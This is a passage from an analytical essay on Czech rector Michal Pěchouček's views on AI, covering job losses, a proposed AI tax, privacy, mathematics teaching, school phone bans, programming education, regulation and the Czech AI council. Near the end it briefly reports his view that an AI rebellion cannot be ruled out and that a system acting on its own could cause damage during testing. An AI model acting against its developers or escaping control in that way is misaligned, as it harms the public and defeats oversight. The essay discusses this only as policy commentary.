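The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed to the gap. The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, so it is not a count of jobs that AI destroyed. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) describes it as an organisation that helps workers adapt to an AI economy, with AI and technology companies among its participants.

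The American data support a narrower warning than Pěchouček's. So far, young people trying to enter exposed occupations have had the most difficulty, rather than the middle class in general. In the longer term, the burden may fall mostly on poorer workers. In *Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 70% of the employment in declining occupations could be in the two lowest of five pay groups, mainly in office support, sales and transport. They also think the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, although about 11 million people may have to change occupation. Pěchouček could answer that this projection underestimates AI, but he would need evidence beyond his personal feeling to show it.

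### Why he wants a debate on an AI tax

CTU's summary of the *Flow* interview compresses his case for taxing AI into two sentences. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. AI reduces the amount of paid work, especially in well-paid professions.
2. The state collects less tax.
3. The loss has a "fatal" effect on public budgets.
4. Social harmony breaks down.
5. Property loses much of its value.

The data on young workers give the first step some support, but not yet for the economy as a whole. The second step needs an additional assumption, because money that a company stops paying in wages doesn't disappear. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) notes that the main white-collar sectors have lost jobs since late 2022 while their output has kept growing. The effect on tax revenue depends on who receives the money and how heavily the state taxes it.

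Suppose each employee in the team of 100 costs the company one unit a year, and the state takes 40% of labour costs but only 20% of profits. These rates are invented. The example ignores unemployment benefits, and it counts the cost of the AI only where a foreign supplier receives the savings.

| Illustrative case | Tax on labour | Tax on profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 employees | 40 | 0 | 40 |
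| 10 supervisors, company keeps the savings as profit | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| 10 supervisors, savings go to a foreign AI supplier | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 supervisors, company keeps the savings, 45 of the others find equally paid work | 22 | 18 | 40 |

So Pěchouček's second step is plausible for a country like the Czech Republic, which relies heavily on taxes and social insurance contributions from wages and buys much of its AI from American companies. But in this example, revenue recovers fully if half the people who lost their jobs find equally good ones. His third step therefore depends on lasting losses across the economy, which the American figures don't show so far.

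He asserts the last two steps without arguing for them. States can raise other taxes, borrow or cut spending before a budget shortfall turns into social breakdown. Serious unrest would probably lower the value of homes and businesses, but if AI makes its owners richer, they could bid up the price of land. The claim about property values is perhaps most useful as an appeal to people with property, who might otherwise think that other people's unemployment doesn't concern them.

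In its summary, CTU says only that a debate is in order and gives no tax base or rate. The form matters because a tax on use might charge companies for each AI subscription or for computing power, while a tax on returns would take a share of the profits that AI produces. In a Czech paper on AI and human capital, Radim Valenčík writes that people often recommend taxing the work of robots without thinking through the consequences.

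The main economic objection is that such a tax would discourage companies from using a technology that makes them more productive, and so reduce the income from which the state collects all its other taxes. The Czech Fiscal Council, which monitors public finances, has argued in a blog post that technology usually destroys old ways of organising work rather than work itself. It wants policy to help people retrain and move to more productive jobs instead of protecting every existing job, and it considers the choice between using AI and holding it back crucial for public finances. A tax on use also conflicts with one of Pěchouček's own aims, which is to bring AI into Czech companies. He gave his April interview at the launch of a national centre meant to do this.

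Supporters of an AI tax can reply that it should fall on profits, so that companies still have a reason to adopt AI as long as they keep most of the gain. They can add that the present tax system already favours machines. If the state taxes labour more heavily than software, a company may replace an employee with software that is no better at the job, just to save tax. But a Czech tax on profits would miss much of the money that goes to American suppliers, and a tax on use that reached it would probably make AI more expensive for Czech companies. An international agreement could reduce the problem but would be difficult to negotiate within his five years.

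Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He considers full employment a better goal than cash payments to people who have lost their jobs. His plan would address Pěchouček's fear of social breakdown more directly than a tax that only covered the budget shortfall, and people in the new jobs would also pay tax on their wages.

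## What he asks of universities, governments and Europe

The AI tax is one of Pěchouček's newer proposals. While he worked for Avast and Gen, he looked mainly to individuals and technology companies to defend against manipulation. As rector, he asks more of schools, researchers and the state.

### Privacy tools

In October 2019 he said on Avast's blog that people should trade some convenience for more anonymity and curiosity. Revealing less about themselves online would give services less material for predicting their tastes, and curiosity would lead them to look for what those services don't show them. He called privacy a human right and wanted companies to give people tools and guidance for protecting it.

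In March 2023 he told CXOTalk that large stores of personal data were "the wrong design of the Internet", because one break-in can expose hundreds of thousands of people. He wanted people to keep their data in their own secure digital wallets. A company that needed to verify something would check the wallet without copying its contents. An online shop, for example, could confirm that a customer is over 18 without learning her date of birth. Thieves would have to attack wallets one at a time. The wallet would offer less protection against recommendation systems, because a video service learns people's tastes from what they watch on it.

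He also thought that people could no longer install a security program and forget about it. He wanted new tools to work alongside them, explain suspicious messages and reward them for taking care, as a game does. Language models could help by recognising fraudulent text, although he considered general chatbots too unreliable for a company to use in telling customers what not to click. One of his teams had built software that explained how an app or website affected privacy. He said people weren't ready to act on it, and mostly ignored privacy altogether or switched to a more private search engine.

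These remedies suited his employer, Gen. He wanted an industry to protect people from algorithmic manipulation as the security industry had protected them from malware, and Gen would have been an obvious supplier. But he also said that no product would stop every scam and that the most effective weapon was people who are "mentally fit" and keen to check sources. He later gave a similar reason for moving to the university, telling E15's magazine, in the version that CTU posted, that working with people does more for society's resilience than relying on technology.

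### Mathematics and reading

According to CTU's summary of the *Flow* interview, Pěchouček considers mathematics the best medicine against disinformation and the pitfalls of AI, and thinks reading is essential too. The summary doesn't include his reasons, but presumably mathematics teaches people to work out what follows from a claim, and reading teaches them to follow a long argument and compare it with others.

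People who can do some arithmetic are harder to mislead with percentages. Suppose a company advertises that its app catches 99% of scam messages and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine ones. If one message in a hundred is a scam, then out of 10,000 messages the app flags 99 of the 100 scams and 99 of the 9,900 genuine messages, so half of its warnings are false.

But a request for money sent from a friend's stolen account may contain no faulty reasoning. The reader has to suspect the sender, and mathematics gives little practice in that. It also doesn't show people the opinions that a news feed leaves out. The habit of checking sources, which he praised in 2023, helps against more of the dangers he describes.

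In July 2026 he told E15 that people who master mathematics and physics need not fear technological change. In November, a Czech Radio headline attributed to him the view that mathematics was under "brutal" attack from AI. The headline alone doesn't show whether he meant research, teaching or careers. By then, AI had solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) describes the shock in the discipline. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society had asked its president to declare an AI "emergency".

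On 2 June, before his July interview, mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union supported. According to CDR.cz's *Technologické firmy míří s AI do matematiky* (2026) ("Technology companies are moving into mathematics with AI"), the declaration warned of faulty proofs, pressure from companies and a weaker role for human judgement.

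If Pěchouček meant in July that a mathematical education guarantees a career, his November statement undermines that claim. It weakens his case for mathematics as training less. A student who works through a proof gains some skill in telling a good argument from a bad one, and she doesn't get that practice when a machine supplies the theorem. People will also still have to judge whether the statement a machine has proved is the one they need.

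But the practice is becoming easier to avoid because a chatbot can do the exercises, and students may see less reason to spend years on a skill employers no longer reward. The Fields medallist Alessio Figalli is also more worried about teaching than about research. In ETH Zurich's *No AI will replace mathematicians, but I am concerned about education* (2026), he and 24 other leading mathematicians warn of pitfalls in the use of AI. Mathematics can still train judgement, but only if schools find ways to make students do the work themselves.

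### Psychologists and phones

Pěchouček told E15 that society produces very few psychologists and called this a "huge shame". He hopes that training more would reduce the use of AI for therapy. It would if people turn to chatbots because they can't get an appointment, but some probably prefer a chatbot because it is cheap, answers at night or spares them embarrassment. Psychologists also take years to train, so extra university places would add few within the five years in which he expects big changes.

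In spring 2026 he signed a petition asking the government to restrict smartphones in all schools. He argued that phones make teachers less effective and take up time that children could spend being creative without interruption. Later, in June, the government submitted a bill that would ban phones during lessons and breaks from September 2027, with exceptions for health and teaching, according to Reuters' *Czech government plans to ban mobile phones in schools from 2027* (2026).

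The evidence supports his point about attention, but it doesn't show that phone bans generally improve results. IRTIS's *A Ban on Mobile Phones in Schools Is Not a Universal Solution* (2026) reports a Masaryk University team's analysis of data from 21 countries, including the Czech Republic. Pupils in schools with bans were less distracted, but in several countries bans were also associated with more disruption in class and, through it, worse results in mathematics. Bans may not have caused the disruption, since schools with unruly classes may be more likely to ban phones. Still, the finding is awkward for Pěchouček, who wants both fewer phones and better mathematics.

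### Programming and work written by AI

In CTU's version of his *Vogue* interview, Pěchouček said he would immediately change how universities teach programming, because programmers now work with AI agents and models, but wouldn't drop any subject. In November he told Czech Radio that students still have to learn what an algorithm is, how complex a problem is and how much memory it needs, even though people no longer write the program by hand.

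Those fundamentals still matter because code from an AI model may pass a small test and then fail on real data, and a programmer who doesn't understand complexity won't foresee the failure. For example, a program that compares every record in a list with every other makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 records, but about 500 billion for a million.

He wants CTU to teach how people will program in a year's time, but he told E15 that getting new degree programmes accredited takes a very long time. He also expects fewer students to choose computer science, and would like to combine software engineering with fields such as biomedicine or architecture. In AutoSAP's machine-translated interview from June, he puts unemployment among American software engineering graduates at 50%, a claim that could deter more students but is far above the roughly 7% reported for computer science.

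Pěchouček has said that one AI will partly check assignments written by another. This is a problem in every subject, because if a student hands in a chatbot's work and another chatbot marks it, the mark doesn't show what the student understands. Oral exams and supervised work would help, but they take up teachers' time. Czech Radio describes the wider task for universities as preserving young scientists' deep understanding when AI tools push them towards superficiality.

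Pěchouček nevertheless wants universities to move faster. He told *Vogue* that in other fields he would "measure twice, cut once", but that he tells universities to be brave and try everything because they are so conservative. CTU reported in June that he had persuaded Ondřej Vaněk, who helped build Blindspot Solutions, to return to the university and work on its AI strategy.

In April he told Czech Television that AI would be useful at every stage of research, according to a transcript posted by CTU. It would process the scientific literature, test hypotheses that now require a laboratory and help write articles, while human scientists decided which problems to solve. But scientists learn to recognise a good problem partly by reading, experimenting and writing. If AI takes over those stages, universities will have to find another way to teach that skill.

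### Safety research and regulation

Pěchouček told TV Noe (2026) that research on ethics and safety was lagging behind AI, referring to the impact of that research rather than the amount. If companies ignore what safety researchers find, a law obliging them to act on the findings will help more than additional grants.

As rector, he can influence part of this. He told AutoSAP that CTU departments study the properties of AI models, look for risks of misuse and develop protective technology, but he gave no budget or target. His new programme offers 50 million crowns to ten research groups in any of CTU's fields. He also said that a university's usefulness to society is proportional to the money it draws from industry, a standard by which research showing that a profitable product is unsafe could look useless.

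He made his fullest case for regulation in the same interview. He said it makes no sense to leave AI unregulated when governments regulate food, medicines and cars. People take medicines without knowing how they are made, because they trust the rules behind them. He would like similar assurance that ChatGPT would never suggest to his children that they jump under a train.

The comparison with medicines works best for that kind of harm, where a product injures the person using it. It is less useful for cyberattacks, the danger he considers greatest, because a model can be safe for its users and still help them attack someone else. To prevent that, a government has to control who can use the model and for what. A chatbot is also harder to test, because people can ask it for almost anything, while a medicine has a few approved uses.

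Asked whether AI itself would harm us, he said people would, by misusing it. He said he didn't believe AI had a will to harm anyone, then added, "Well, not yet." Citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, he said a rebellion by AI could not be ruled out. Rules on access would do little against a system that acted on its own, since it could cause damage while its developer was still testing it, and he proposed no rules for that case.

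Pěchouček also told AutoSAP that AI was unregulated. That was incorrect for Europe, where the EU's AI Act had been in force since August 2024. The Act bans AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm, which is close to his main worry. Since August 2025 it has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. He may have meant that these rules are too weak, or he may have been thinking of the United States, but he didn't mention the Act. There is no record of his opinion of it, or of whether he would want licences, compulsory testing or limits on computing power for the most advanced models.

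In the sources cited here, Pěchouček also doesn't discuss the best-known proposal to slow AI down. In 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more advanced than GPT-4 (Pehe, 2026, *Neregulovaný vývoj umělé inteligence je hrozba pro lidstvo. Politici přešlapují*, "The unregulated development of AI is a threat to humanity. Politicians dither"). Pěchouček's conversations with CXOTalk and *Forbes* came out shortly before the letter, and he doesn't mention it in the 2026 interviews with *Vogue*, E15 or AutoSAP. His regret about safety research would be a reason to support a pause, but his belief that little short of war or disease can stop AI suggests he would doubt that one could work.

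### Europe's lag and the government's AI council

Pěchouček doesn't think excessive regulation is the main reason Europe trails the United States and China in AI, according to Goldbergerová's summary of the *Hrot* interview. She asks what is holding back innovation in the EU but doesn't give his answer.

When *Vogue*'s interviewer mentioned America's free capital market, Pěchouček said that the United States is unified while the EU is much less integrated, which gives American start-ups an advantage. Critics of EU regulation could answer that dealing with 27 national legal systems is also a regulatory burden. If that is the problem, common European rules would help, but simply having fewer rules might not.

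He considers Europe a "superpower" in science, because its Horizon Europe programme attracts applicants from as far away as Canada and Japan. He told AutoSAP that the link between good universities and competitive industry is "completely direct". The influence may also run the other way, since rich countries can afford better universities. Good research can also produce little business, as it has at CTU. Brejlová reports in *ČVUT chce být českým Stanfordem* ("CTU wants to be the Czech Stanford") that the university has created nine spin-offs, companies that grow out of university research, in its whole history, six of them in the past year.

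Pěchouček wants CTU to support 20 start-ups a year. His model is Munich, where an incubator affiliated with the technical university produces about 140. He and his vice-rector Jakub Nešetřil think founders should leave the university completely, because a company needs all their time. Nešetřil expects results in about seven years, after Pěchouček's current term ends.

He has also set up a council of business leaders to remove obstacles between CTU and industry. Hronová (2026) reports in *Průša, Kijonková, Vlček a další* ("Průša, Kijonková, Vlček and others") that some academics fear business will gain too much influence over universities. His statement to AutoSAP that he wouldn't adapt the university to industry's short-term tasks partly answers this concern.

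In April he helped launch the National Artificial Intelligence Centre, which brings together six universities and dozens of companies from energy, healthcare and security. He told Czech Television that Czech science was good enough for the country to become a think tank for AI instead of copying trends set by others.

He defended European language models in the same interview. He said Europe needs key technologies at home to be resilient, and he was glad that a Czech professor, Jan Hajič, leads the project to build such models with more than 20 research institutions. His account of Mythos strengthens the argument, because an American company, Anthropic, decided which companies got early access to prepare for attacks, Microsoft and Apple among them. A European model would reduce dependence on American companies only if it were good enough for the same work, and Europe would still need foreign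 chips to train it.

Pěchouček now has a formal route to the government. On 9 November 2026 Prime Minister Andrej Babiš announced a Government Council for Artificial Intelligence. Vladimír Mařík, who heads CTU's institute for informatics, robotics and cybernetics, initiated it, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Je to velké téma, říká o AI Babiš a založí Radu vlády* ("It's a big topic, Babiš says of AI, and will set up a government council", 2026).

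Brejlová reports in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák* ("Czechia has a council for AI, with Pěchouček and Rehák among its members") that the council will coordinate the national AI strategy and prepare proposals for major government decisions, focusing on the use of AI in public administration, companies and start-ups. The prime minister chairs the council, and its members are unpaid.

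Several council members know Pěchouček well, including Hajič and Mařík. Ondřej Vlček recruited him to Avast, and Martin Rehák founded Resistant AI, in which Pěchouček has invested. The members are well qualified, but people with such close ties may be slow to criticise one another's projects. Brejlová mentioned neither safety research nor jobs when she described the council's remit, so Pěchouček may have to raise those subjects himself.

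On the same day, the government approved a bill that would give most supervision under the AI Act to the Czech Telecommunication Office, and some areas to the central bank and the data protection office. The council won't police AI companies. The bill, which still has to pass through parliament, would also let companies test new AI in a controlled environment.
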